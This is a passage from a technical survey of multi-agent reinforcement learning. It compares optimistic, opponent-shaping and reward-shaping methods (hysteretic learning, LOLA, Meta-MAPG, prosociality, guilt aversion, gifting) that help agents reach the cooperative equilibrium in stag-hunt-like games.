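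The same mistake can lead agents to choose the hare in a stag hunt. Suppose the hare gives a reward of 3 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 1. A distributed Q-learner soon values the hare at 3, more than the 2 from hunting the stag together.

Hysteretic learning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When both agents always play B, a hysteretic learner values the gamble at 14/(1 + β/α), which is more than 11 if β/α is below 0.27. But by the balance equation, two agents that start from random play in the original climbing game both prefer A only if β/α is below 1/7. At that ratio, the learner values the gamble at 12.25. So any fixed ratio low enough to prevent relative overgeneralisation also makes the agent overrate joint B after enough tries. Lenient learning can avoid this conflict because it is optimistic early on and averages later.

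Palmer and colleagues use the size of a loss to tell mistakes from bad luck. In their method, *negative update intervals*, an agent keeps a range of acceptable returns for each major choice and discards any episode whose return falls below that range. The lower end starts at the best return the agent has seen for that choice, then moves down slowly, and only after episodes whose return comes close to the best. The agent averages returns within the range as usual. In the random climbing game, the agent can learn from both the 14 and the 0 while discarding the −30, so it can value joint B at 7 and joint A at 11.

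This works only if there is a gap between the lowest reward a well-coordinated pair gets through bad luck and the penalty for a mismatch. If the two overlap, no reward range can separate them. The agent must also know which choice each episode represents. That is obvious in a matrix game, but in a longer task someone has to define the categories of choice.

### The firemen test

Palmer and colleagues tested these methods with neural networks in a grid world based on the climbing game. Two firemen each collect one piece of equipment and then meet at a fire. Each gets 0.8 if both bring explosives (A), 0.6 if both bring fire extinguishers (B), 0.4 if both bring fire blankets (C), and −1 if one brings explosives and the other an extinguisher. They cannot change equipment during an episode once they have chosen it. In one layout the agents can see each other choose, and in the other they cannot.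 The grid world has about 16 million combinations of state and action, not counting some cells specific to each layout or the ten civilians who wander into the way in some tests. Each method had 30 training runs per setting. Each run lasted 5,000 episodes, or 10,000 for lenient learning and for every method in the tests with civilians.

With fixed rewards, sufficiently optimistic agents mostly learned to bring explosives. Hysteretic learners did so when β was half of α, but drifted towards fire blankets when β was 0.9 of α. When two extinguishers paid 1 on 60% of occasions and nothing otherwise, the more optimistic hysteretic learners shifted towards extinguishers. With β at half of α, the balance equation gives that gamble a value of 0.75, close enough to the 0.8 for explosives that a small error in a network's estimate can reverse the ranking.

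Hysteretic learners with β at 0.7 or 0.9 of α reached the best outcome in many runs of the open layout, where they could see each other, but in only two runs when they chose out of sight. In the open layout, an agent can wait, see what the other has picked, and match it. This removes the simultaneous choice that makes a stag hunt difficult, though it isn't communication in the usual sense.

Negative update intervals worked best. The agents mostly ended with explosives in both layouts, though a couple of runs failed when the agents chose out of each other's sight and every reward was random. Lenient learners also struggled in that setting. Palmer and colleagues found no good speed for reducing leniency. If it fell too quickly, the agents were no longer forgiving when they went through a period of mismatches, and if it fell slowly, they had not settled even after 10,000 episodes. The delay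 was worse because the number of temperatures to reduce grows with the number of situations. *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that lenient methods need too much tuning to suit complex environments. The firemen results support this objection, although negative update intervals also have settings to tune and rely on a program that identifies the equipment used.

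### An optimist with the wrong partner

All of these tests train two agents with the same rule. In a stag hunt between agents from different developers, one agent might use an optimistic rule while the other does not. The optimistic agent's losses would then depend on whether its partner is still learning.

Suppose a distributed Q-learner has experienced one joint hunt and now always hunts. If its partner is an ordinary learner that still explores, the partner will find that hunting earns 2 and the hare 1, and will start hunting too. Until then, the distributed Q-learner earns −2 per round instead of the 1 it would get from the hare. It therefore loses 3 in each round of waiting, which takes three rounds of joint hunting to recover. If the partner learns quickly, this optimism benefits both.

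If the partner has stopped learning and always takes the hare, the distributed learner's estimate of hunting stays at 2, so it keeps hunting and loses 3 per round for as long as the game lasts. A hysteretic learner eventually stops hunting. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, its estimate takes 29 rounds to fall from 2 to below the hare's 1, and it loses 87 in total. An ordinary learner with α = 0.1 takes 3 rounds and loses 9.

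A partner who hunts only some of the time can do more lasting harm to a hysteretic learner than a partner who never hunts. With the same two rates, the learner keeps hunting with any partner who hunts more than about 23% of the time, although hunting is only worthwhile above 75%. If its partner always hunts half the time, the learner estimates the payoff from hunting at about 1.64, but the true average is 0. It therefore keeps hunting indefinitely and earns an average of 1 less per round than it would by not hunting.

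### Assuming that partners will do what is best

Optimistic Q-learners overrate actions with random payoffs because they keep only one value per action, so they can't tell whether a high payoff came from the partner's choice or from luck. An agent that sees its partner's actions can keep a separate average payoff for each combination of actions. It can then assume that its partner will choose well without also assuming good luck.

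*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) presents a policy-gradient method based on this idea. A critic estimates the value of every combination of actions. When the agent updates its policy, it ignores what its partners did and assumes they will respond to each of its actions in the way that is best for the agent. In the paper's stag hunt, hunting the stag yields 4 if the partner also hunts it and 0 if not, while hunting the hare yields 3 if the partner hunts the stag and 2 if not. Against a partner that chooses at random, the stag yields 2 on average and the hare 2.5, so an ordinary policy gradient favors the hare. Under the method's assumption, the stag yields 4 and the hare 3, so the gradient favors the stag.

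The method replaces the advantage of hunting, D(y), with h − c, which is positive in every stag hunt and does not depend on what the partner does. If the critic's estimates are accurate, both agents therefore move towards hunting stag from any starting point at which they still sometimes hunt it, and the hare equilibrium no longer has a basin of attraction.

The assumption is justified in what Christianos and colleagues call no-conflict games, where the joint policies that are best for one agent are best for all. These include the stag hunt and any game with a shared reward, but not the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the method assumes that the partner will cooperate whatever the agent does. Under that assumption defection has a payoff of 5 and cooperation a payoff of 3, so both agents defect. The method therefore does not help when the agents' interests conflict, and a developer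 needs to rule out such a conflict before relying on it.

Christianos and colleagues compared Pareto Actor-Critic with seven other algorithms, using five seeds for each. It was the only one to reach the best outcome in the penalty game and in both the two-agent and three-agent climbing games. In a foraging task where each agent receives 1 for a successful joint attempt and loses 0.6 for a failed one, only this method and a variant of it earned returns well above zero with two agents. In a task where two agents push a boulder, its returns were negative for the first half of training because the agents kept attempting joint pushes that failed. It ended with higher returns than the others, but failed attempts during training may do harm if the agents are learning in the real world.

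They also tried the method on all 21 structurally different no-conflict games with two players and two actions, and it succeeded on every seed. But 15 of those games have only one equilibrium, so they don't test whether the method can reach the better of two. Independent Q-learners consistently solved all but three of the games, and those three all resemble the stag hunt. In at least two of the three, p* is exactly one half, which makes those games much easier than a stag hunt with a heavy penalty.

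Pareto Actor-Critic's success in the penalty game is harder to explain. The method assigns a value of 10 to both good joint choices, whichever one the partner is aiming for, so its objective gives an agent no reason to match its partner. Sheng and colleagues describe the same problem in a game with two equally good joint choices. If each agent chooses between them independently with equal probability, the pair mismatches half the time. Agents trained with a Q-learning version of the method sometimes mismatched in the penalty game and incurred the −100. Pareto Actor-Critic may avoid this because its critics learn sooner about the combinations that the agents try more often, but that would be a side effect of training that the objective does not ensure.

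Training with this method is also not fully independent. During training, each agent's critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents, although afterwards each policy acts on its own observations alone. The critic does not need the partner's rewards or policy parameters, so in a one-shot stag hunt, one agent could use the method without its partner's help by observing the partner's action after each round. In larger tasks, the agents have to share what they observe, and the number of action combinations grows quickly. With ten agents and four actions each, an agent has to consider 262,144 combinations of its partners' actions at every step. The variant that avoids this growth considers agents in pairs, but it settled on a worse equilibrium in the three-agent climbing game, where the best outcome requires all three.

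### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Optimistic learners assume that their partner will improve, whereas an opponent-shaping agent calculates how its own behaviour will affect that improvement. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this approach in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2017). An ordinary learner estimates how a change in its policy would affect its reward against the partner's current policy. LOLA instead estimates the reward after the partner has taken one learning step, and accounts for how the agent's own policy affects the size and direction of that step.

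The effect is easy to calculate in the running example for two agents that adjust their hunting probabilities x and y directly. The partner's next step is ηD(x), where η is its learning rate and D(x) = 4x − 3. Increasing x a little therefore increases that step by 4η times as much. If the partner hunts more, player 1's payoff rises at a rate of 4x, because a hunter gains 4 when its partner joins in and a player taking the hare gains nothing. Multiplying these two effects gives LOLA's correction, and x changes at the rate

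D(y) + 16ηx.

Player 1 now has a second reason to hunt, because hunting today teaches its partner to hunt tomorrow. This correction is never negative in a stag hunt, because Player 1's hunting always makes hunting more attractive to its partner, and Player 1 never earns less when its partner hunts more.

When both agents use LOLA, the boundary between the basins moves from x + y = 1.5 to x + y = 1.5/(1 + 4η). At η = 0.05, this raises the share of uniformly random starts that lead to the stag equilibrium from 12.5% to 28%. If only player 1 uses LOLA, the share is about 21%, so a developer who controls one agent gets a good part of the benefit. But two agents that each start by hunting stag half the time are far enough from the original boundary that they still reach the hare equilibrium unless η is above 0.125.

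LOLA became known for its results in a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that two LOLA agents with simple policies learned tit-for-tat in this game, with each mostly copying the other's previous move.

LOLA's weakness is that it assumes its partner is an ordinary learner. When both agents use LOLA, each expects the other to adapt without trying to shape it in return, which *COLA* (2022) describes as "arrogant" behaviour. This does no harm in a stag hunt, because both corrections point to the outcome that both agents prefer. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, both corrections favour driving straight. LOLA's corrections can also move the learners away from an equilibrium where they would otherwise have stayed. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable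 Games* (2018) addresses this by restoring a term that LOLA drops, while *COLA* does so by making the agents' predictions of each other consistent.

### Steering learners into the stag's basin

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Dong-Ki Kim and colleagues, 2020) extends LOLA's one-step lookahead to longer sequences of learning with an algorithm called Meta-MAPG. The algorithm draws partners from a range of starting policies, simulates several rounds of learning by all the agents, and adjusts the learner's starting policy to increase the learner's rewards over the whole sequence. Kim and colleagues wanted agents that adapt quickly to new partners. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) uses the same update to influence which equilibrium the agents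 reach.

They split the update into an ordinary policy gradient and two corrections. The own-learning correction accounts for how the agent's present policy affects its own later updates. The peer-learning correction accounts for how that policy affects the partner's later updates, as LOLA does. At an equilibrium the own-learning correction is zero, because the agent can't gain by changing its own policy, but the peer-learning correction need not be, because the agent may still benefit if its partner's policy changes.

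The stag hunt suggests why an agent's own learning has so little influence on the result. Whether hunting is currently worthwhile for player 1 depends only on how likely its partner is to hunt. With small steps, looking ahead to its own updates can make player 1 move faster or slower but can't reverse its direction, while looking ahead to its partner's updates can reverse it.

#### The alignment condition

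Peer learning helps if the correction pulls the agents towards the developer's target equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues measure this with μ_M, which is positive if, for small displacements from the target in any direction, the change in the correction points back towards the target. Ordinary policy gradient is guaranteed to converge within a ball of radius μ/(2L) around the target, where μ is the strength of its pull towards the target and L bounds how quickly that pull changes with position. If μ_M is positive, adding the correction with a small weight λ increases the guaranteed radius to (μ + λμ_M)/(2L).

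The correction also moves the point where learning stops, by an amount roughly proportional to λ, so the agents may end near an equilibrium of the original game without reaching it. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore apply the correction early in training and then fade it out or switch it off, a schedule they call shape-then-cool. If the agents are inside the target's ball when the fading begins and stay there, ordinary policy gradient then brings them to the target equilibrium. The developer can decide when to make the switch by tracking something observable, such as how often the agents cooperate.

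The theorem doesn't strictly cover the main experiment, so the experiment's results have to be judged without it. The agents in that experiment use the logistic parameter θ, so they hunt with certainty only as θ goes to infinity, and no ball of finite radius can surround a point at infinity.

#### From 27.0% to 42.6%

Shcherbinin and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a stag hunt from a 21 by 21 grid spanning the full range of starting probabilities. With ordinary policy gradient, 27.0% of the grid ended at the stag equilibrium, compared with 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. In 72 of the 441 cells, most runs reached the stag equilibrium only with Meta-MAPG, and no cell changed in the other direction. The gains lay along the boundary between the two outcomes under ordinary policy gradient, as expected from the LOLA calculation.

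The paper does not give the game's payoffs. For this kind of learner, a basin of 27% implies a p* of roughly 0.7, so the game was probably about as hard as the running example. Most experiments with matrix games have skipped this range.

To find out which correction was responsible, they repeated the training with each one alone, using 100 seeds per version. They did the same in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

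| Update | Stag hunt: runs that cooperated | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: runs that cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

Adding only the own-learning correction made no difference in either game, and peer learning accounted for the whole gain in the stag hunt. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both corrections together did slightly better than peer learning alone (37% against 32%), but the 95% intervals overlap widely. In the stag hunt, the intervals for 27% and 42% overlap slightly, but comparing them understates the evidence for a difference because the versions shared their seeds. The grid result, with 72 cells gained and none lost, is more convincing.

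Larger updates did not explain Meta-MAPG's advantage either. When Shcherbinin and colleagues raised ordinary policy gradient's learning rate until its early steps were as large as Meta-MAPG's, it reached the stag outcome from only 27.2% of starts, compared with 43.3% for Meta-MAPG. Increasing the weight λ from 0 to 5 raised the share of starts that reached the stag outcome from 29.8% to 62.8%.

Fading the correction out made no measurable difference, so the schedule's value is only theoretical so far. Over 80 seeds, the agents cooperated in 42.5% of runs with the fading schedule and 41.25% with a constant correction, a difference of one run.

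To check alignment, they compared the direction of the first peer-learning correction with the direction to the stag corner. The average cosine was 0.83, where 1 means the directions are identical. This is weaker support than it appears, because the LOLA calculation shows that, with one step of look-ahead, the correction increases both agents' hunting in any stag hunt. The cosine could therefore hardly have been negative. The check shows that the correction works as intended in this game, but a better test would use games in which it might point the wrong way.

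A basin of 42.6% also probably leaves out the most important starting point, where both agents hunt the stag half the time. In a symmetric game like this one, the boundary should pass through the centre of the square when the two basins are about equal in size. Because the stag's basin is still below half, agents that start at the centre would still end at the hare. The 62.8% basin at λ = 5 probably includes this point, but the theorem applies only to small λ.

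#### Neural networks

The method has not yet shown a reliable benefit with neural networks. Shcherbinin and colleagues added approximate versions of the corrections to PPO and trained 25 seeds of each version on five tasks. The only task that showed a difference worth discussing was a layout of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a counter separates two cooks and neither can make soup alone.

| Version | Average final return | Best seed |
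|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent PPO | 3.10 | 34.5 |
| Own learning only | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Peer learning only | 4.77 | 117 |
| Both corrections | 2.71 | 33 |
| Both, then switched off | 0.21 | 2.25 |

The median was zero for every version. One seed accounted for almost all of the peer-learning average, and the other 24 averaged about 0.09. Four seeds of ordinary PPO learned something useful, but none did in the version that switched the corrections off at a fixed time, perhaps because the agents had not yet learned to cooperate by then. In the other four tasks, the versions performed about equally well or equally badly. Shcherbinin and colleagues say these results do not show an advantage over PPO.

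### What a learner must know about its partner

The methods need very different amounts of information during training, which limits where a developer can use them.

| Method | What the agent needs besides its own actions and rewards |
|---|---|
| Distributed, hysteretic and lenient Q-learning | Nothing |
| Negative update intervals | A way to tell which major choice each episode represents |
| Pareto Actor-Critic | The partners' actions and, in larger tasks, their observations |
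| LOLA | The partner's policy parameters, rewards and learning rate |
| Meta-MAPG | A range of likely starting policies for the partner, and a way to simulate its learning |

A LOLA learner can estimate its partner's parameters from the partner's behaviour instead of reading them directly. It still needs to know the partner's reward function to predict the direction of the partner's next step. A developer who trains both agents has all this information, but could also start both above p*. For agents from different companies, every method except the optimistic ones in the first row requires some disclosure or guesswork.

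Shaping has one advantage over optimism when the partner is not what the agent expected. If the partner's policy is fixed, a shaping agent is wrong to assume that its partner learns, but its update still includes the ordinary gradient, which reflects what the partner actually does. In the running example, suppose a LOLA agent with η = 0.05 meets a partner that always takes the hare. The agent's hunting probability x changes at a rate of −3 + 0.8x, which is always negative, so the agent gives up the hunt. The imagined benefit of teaching the partner can outweigh the real losses only if η is above 0.1875, in which case an agent that starts out hunting nearly all the time keeps hunting alone.

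## Which changes to the reward make the better outcome more likely?

The optimistic and opponent-shaping rules take the rewards as given. A developer can also change the reward an agent learns from without changing the task's actual payoffs. The simplest change would be a bonus for hunting. A penalty for unsafe conduct works the same way, but both require the developer to know in advance which conduct is good. Most methods in this section avoid this requirement by linking an agent's reward to its partner's, or by varying the rewards and observing what the agents learn.

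### Caring about the partner's payoff

Peysakhovich and Lerer make an agent *prosocial* by training it on (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 weights both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 ignores its own reward.

This changes the agent's payoff only when the two players choose differently, because otherwise they receive the same reward. A lone hunter now also counts its partner's hare, so its payoff rises from g to g + α(c − g). An agent that takes the hare while its partner hunts now counts the partner's injury, so its payoff falls from c to c − α(c − g). The loss from leaving the hare equilibrium therefore shrinks by α(c − g), and the loss from abandoning a joint hunt grows by the same amount. Their sum stays the same, which gives

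p*(α) = (m − g − α(c − g)) / (h − c + m − g).

With the payoffs in the running example, the critical belief is 0.75(1 − α), so it falls from 0.75 for a selfish agent (α = 0) to 0.375 at α = 0.5.

At α = 0.5 the critical belief is below one half in every stag hunt, however large the penalty for hunting alone. Both mismatched outcomes are then worth (c + g)/2 to the agent, so against a partner who hunts half the time, only h and m affect the choice, and hunting is better because h is larger. But the critical belief can be very close to one half. At g = −98 it is 0.495, so two prosocial agents that each start by hunting 49% of the time still end up with the hare.

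Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the stag outcome's basin of attraction grows with either player's α, and that one sufficiently prosocial agent is enough to lead both players to hunt. Once that agent's α reaches (m − g)/(c − g), its critical belief is zero, so it does at least as well by hunting as by not hunting, whatever its partner does. A partner who learns this will hunt too. They extend the result to two-player games with more actions, as long as every pair of actions forms a generalised stag hunt.

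The threshold is high, ranging from 0.75 in the mildest of Tang and colleagues' matrix games to 0.98 in the harshest. For the payoffs in the running example it is 1, so the agent must be wholly selfless, and even then the guarantee is weak. When the partner takes the hare, it gets 1 whatever the agent does, so a selfless agent's reward is the same for either choice. If the partner quickly stops hunting the stag, a gradient learner therefore gets almost no training signal towards the stag.

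Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against values of α near 1, because an agent with such a value may learn a policy that is bad for itself and for the pair. With α at or below 0.5, an agent gives up reward only when its partner gains more than the agent loses. They therefore tested only α = 0 and α = 0.5. The table shows what α = 0.5 does in the running example if both agents use gradient ascent on their probabilities of hunting.

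| Agents with α = 0.5 | Critical beliefs | Share of uniformly random starts that reach the stag | Outcome if both start at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 and 0.75 | 12.5% | Hare |
| One | 0.375 and 0.75 | 38% | Hare |
| Both | 0.375 and 0.375 | 72% | Stag |

Making one agent prosocial triples the stag's basin, but a pair that starts at even odds still doesn't end up hunting stag. The prosocial agent hunts more at first, but its selfish partner hunts less and falls below the 37.5% that the prosocial agent needs before the prosocial agent reaches the 75% that the partner needs. To bring this pair to the stag, the single agent would need an α above 2/3, which is more than Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend. When c equals m, one agent at α = 0.5 can bring a pair from even odds to the stag only if the original p* is below 2/3.

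Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient agents on the running game in matrix experiments with various values of g. Prosociality made the stag outcome more likely but did not guarantee it, and one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. This matches the calculation above for mild penalties, where one prosocial agent is enough, but by that calculation one should do worse than two as g drops below −1.

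### Networks and weak links

With more than two players, the influence of one prosocial agent depends on how many others respond to it. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents played only with the central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted. When every agent played every other, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

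This is because, under the running payoffs, an outer agent on the star hunts if the central agent hunts more than 75% of the time, and no other agent affects its payoff. In the fully connected group, each agent has four neighbours. If one of them always hunts, the share of the time the other three must hunt to make hunting worthwhile falls only from 75% to 67%.

They also tested the weak-link game, in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. A player who chooses effort e receives A × (the lowest effort in the group) − e. If A is above 1, any common level of effort is an equilibrium, and in the best one everybody chooses 5. The players coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and A was high.

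Peysakhovich and Lerer do not explain this failure, but it follows from the payoff formula. They gave equal weight to each agent's own reward and the group average. Every player already receives the same A × (lowest effort), so averaging leaves that part unchanged and only reduces an agent's penalty per unit of its own effort, from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. Making all five agents prosocial is therefore equivalent to leaving them selfish and raising A by two thirds.

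In the weak-link game, prosociality does far too little to make the highest effort worthwhile. Raising one's effort from 4 to 5 helps only if all four others choose 5, which happens on average once in 1,296 rounds if they choose at random. Against such partners, the extra unit is worthwhile only if A exceeds 1,296 for selfish agents, or about 778 for prosocial ones. With A = 10, the best reply to random partners is an effort of 2 for a selfish agent and 3 for a prosocial one. Prosociality works in the two-player stag hunt because it makes an agent consider the harm it does to its partner by leaving the hunt. In the weak-link game, the main obstacle is the chance that at least one of the four others falls short, and an agent's concern for them doesn't change that chance.

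### Why one agent helped in Harvest but not in the hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained neural networks on four longer games. In their Markov Stag Hunt, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid can pick plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 each. The stag walks towards the nearest agent, and an agent that meets it alone loses points. In Harvest, an agent that picks a young plant gets 1 point, but if either agent picks a mature plant, both get 2. An agent therefore gains from leaving a young plant alone only if the other agent does the same.

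Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest. A selfish agent gains by leaving a young plant only if the chance that somebody will pick it ripe is more than one in two. For a prosocial agent with α = 0.5, a chance of one in four is enough, because it values picking the young plant at only 0.5. Untrained agents often step onto ripe plants by accident and so experience the better outcome. Once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too.

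In the Markov Stag Hunt, making one agent prosocial made little difference. An untrained agent usually steps on the stag when the stag is chasing it and its partner is elsewhere. Prosociality reduces the penalty for this but doesn't turn it into a gain, so the prosocial agent also learns to keep away from the stag. Making both agents prosocial helped somewhat, because each then had a reason to join a partner whom the stag was about to gore. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt, because random exploration almost never brought both onto it together. As in Yasir and colleagues' grid world, the agents first had to discover how to hunt.

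The other two games have many equilibria instead of two. In Escalation, each agent gets 1 point whenever both step together onto a lit square, and then the next square lights up. If one leaves the path, the other receives a penalty proportional to the length of the streak. Escalation Pong applies the same idea to the Atari game, which the agents learn from the screen's pixels. Each hit gives both players a point, and if one misses the ball, the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of the rally. Prosociality raised payoffs fairly smoothly in both games, because agents could learn to trust each other for one more step at a time instead of jumping straight from no cooperation to the best outcome.

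### What a prosocial agent risks

Prosociality is dangerous for an agent if the game is a prisoner's dilemma and its partner is selfish. With the payoffs used earlier, where a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0, an agent with α = 0.5 always prefers to cooperate. It values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2.5 if its partner cooperates, and cooperating at 2.5 and defecting at 1 if its partner defects. A selfish partner therefore learns to defect against it, and earns 5 while the prosocial agent earns 0. The limit on α has worked as intended, since the pair earns 5 in total instead of the 2 it would earn from mutual defection, but a developer who is paying for only the prosocial agent gets 0 instead of 1.

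A partner that doesn't adapt causes smaller losses. If the partner always takes the hare, an agent with α = 0.5 gives up hunting, because hunting alone is worth −0.5 to it and the hare is worth 1. But if the partner hunts half the time regardless of what the agent does, the agent keeps hunting and earns an average of 0 per round instead of 1, a loss it never recovers. The partner gains 2 per round, so their combined payoff rises.

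Including the partner's reward also adds noise. Suppose each agent's actions affect only its own reward, and the two rewards vary independently by the same amount. Averaging them halves the effect of an agent's action on its training reward but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so the agent needs twice as many samples to detect the effect as it would with its own reward alone. If ten agents' rewards are averaged, it needs ten times as many. Peysakhovich and Lerer expect this to slow learning in most environments, where agents affect one another only weakly.

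A prosocial agent, like a LOLA learner, has to know its partner's reward, so the method is hard to use when the partner comes from another company.

### Guilt instead of general concern

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use a narrower kind of concern. Their agent loses reward only when its partner gets less than the partner expected. The agent keeps estimates of how likely the partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. From these it calculates φ, the payoff the partner presumably expects. If the partner receives r, the agent subtracts θ × max(0, φ − r) from its own reward, where θ is its sensitivity to guilt.

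In the running example, φ is 0.5 if both estimates are one half. If an agent abandons its hunting partner, the partner gets −2, which is 2.5 less than φ. This adds 2.5θ to the agent's loss from leaving the joint hunt, so the critical belief becomes 3/(4 + 2.5θ). The critical belief is below one half when θ exceeds 0.8.

Nguyen and colleagues show that guilt can also remove the hare equilibrium altogether. This requires φ > m, c > m and a large enough θ. The running payoffs don't satisfy c > m, because a partner that takes the hare gets 1 whatever the agent does, so the agent can't reduce its partner's disappointment by hunting the stag. A large θ still makes the hare equilibrium's basin of attraction very small.

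The agent also has to believe that its partner expects more than the payoff they would each get if both hunted hare. In Nguyen and colleagues' matrix game, h = 40, c = 30, m = 20 and g = 0. If both of the agent's estimates equal q, the payoff it thinks its partner expects is φ = 20 − 10q + 30q², which exceeds 20 only when q is above one third. Agents that start with a lower q have to raise it before guilt can remove the hare equilibrium. With θ = 200, guilt-averse agents that updated their estimate of the partner's expectations cooperated from more starting points than those that did not, especially when both agents were initially unlikely to cooperate.

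They also trained PPO agents on a 4 × 4 grid with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2 for h, g, c and m, which gives a p* of 0.67. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate whether they started near the stag or near the hares, while guilt-averse agents learned to hunt together from both positions. Agents with *inequity aversion*, which lose reward when payoffs are unequal, also learned to hunt together from both positions, but more slowly than the guilt-averse agents when starting near the hares. On a larger map, where two agents could collect small treasures or fight a dangerous beast together, adding guilt to an existing exploration method made the agents attack together sooner.

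These results depend on giving each agent its partner's payoffs and, after every episode, a signal showing whether each of them behaved cooperatively. On the larger map, for example, the program counted an agent as cooperative if it attacked the beast at least once. The developer must therefore already be able to recognise the good outcome, so a simple bonus for it might also work.

Most of the tests also paired agents of the same kind. In one exception, a single guilt-averse agent raised the rewards of small groups whose other members used a rule that adjusted to the result of each round. A guilt-averse agent could do much worse with a partner that never adjusts. In the game with payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 0, suppose the partner always takes the hare and has come to expect 30 because the agent always hunts. The agent could switch to the hare and earn 20 instead of 0, but its partner would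 then get 20 instead of 30, and with θ = 200 the guilt would subtract 2,000 from the agent's reward. The agent therefore keeps hunting alone, although this lowers the pair's total from 40 to 30. Unlike guilt aversion, prosociality with α at or below 0.5 rules out sacrifices that lower the pair's total.

### Guessing the partner's payoff, and withdrawing cooperation

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that an agent know its partner's reward. Each agent learns from its own reward how much every combination of actions is worth to it, then swaps the roles to estimate what the same combination is worth to its partner. For example, if an agent has lost 1 point by hunting alone, it assumes that its partner would also lose about 1 point by hunting alone. The agent uses a learned model to predict how its partner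 will respond to each of its actions, and adds the partner's estimated value, multiplied by a weight, to its own value for that action.

In a symmetric stag hunt, this is equivalent to prosociality. A weight of 1 gives both players equal importance and corresponds to α = 0.5. The swap works only if the partner's payoffs have the same ranking as the agent's own, though the numbers may differ. Morri and colleagues tested this with unequal payoffs in three repeated games. These were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name numbers and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus. Pairs of their agents reached the highest total reward in all three games, with both equal and unequal payoffs. QMIX, an established method that trains both agents on their combined reward, did not do so with equal payoffs.

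The experiments also paired a purely cooperative agent with an ordinary PPO learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 per round and PPO averaged 3.7, which is close to complete exploitation. In the stag hunt, the cooperative agent averaged 2.9 and PPO 3.8. Hunting together gave each agent 4, while a lone hunter got −1 and its partner got 3. These averages are consistent with the two hunting together in about 78% of rounds and the cooperative agent hunting alone in the rest. So even in a game where nobody gains from exploitation, unconditional concern for the partner lowered the cooperative agent's own reward whenever the partner failed to adapt.

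Morri and colleagues therefore also gave the agent a hostile policy, learned by subtracting the partner's estimated payoff instead of adding it. The agent switches between the two policies using a rule similar to tit-for-tat. It starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have done for it. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again.

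| Repeated game | Highest possible total | Two PPO agents | PPO with a switching agent trained beforehand | PPO with a switching agent that learns at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

One adopter was enough in the stag hunt. The p* there was about 0.75, if the two PPO agents' total of 4 means that each got 2 from the hare. At that p*, the static calculation predicted that a single agent with α = 0.5 would not be enough from an even start. The switching agent can do better because it meets the same partner repeatedly and cooperates conditionally, so the partner learns that taking the hare affects what the agent does later.

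Punishment was less useful in a more complex game, where two agents collect apples, clean a river so that more apples grow, and can temporarily disable each other. Two PPO agents together earned 14, a PPO agent and the purely cooperative agent earned 18, and a PPO agent and the switching agent earned 16. These differences are weak evidence because the standard deviations were 2 to 5 over five runs. The switching agent also tried to disable its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 times for two cooperative agents trained together. A developer might not accept that behaviour, even if it led to cooperation. The method also handles only two players so far, because with more it would be unclear whom to punish.

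### Letting agents give reward away

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021, *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*) object that prosocial training needs someone who can change other agents' reward functions. In their method the agents stay selfish, but each can give away a fixed amount γ of its own reward when it acts. In the stag hunt, each agent then has four actions: hunt the stag or take the hare, with or without a gift.

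In a one-shot game, a gift reduces the giver's reward by γ and brings nothing in return, so every action is worse with a gift than without one. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that gifting leaves the game's equilibria unchanged, though they do not consider equilibria in which players randomise. Agents should therefore have stopped giving by the end of training, and gifts can affect the outcome only by changing the path the agents take to an equilibrium.

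Each setting used 1,024 randomly initialised pairs of deep Q-learners, with h = 2, c = m = 1 and gifts of 10. The table gives the share of pairs that learned to hunt the stag together.

| Payoff for hunting alone | p* | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.875 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.917 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

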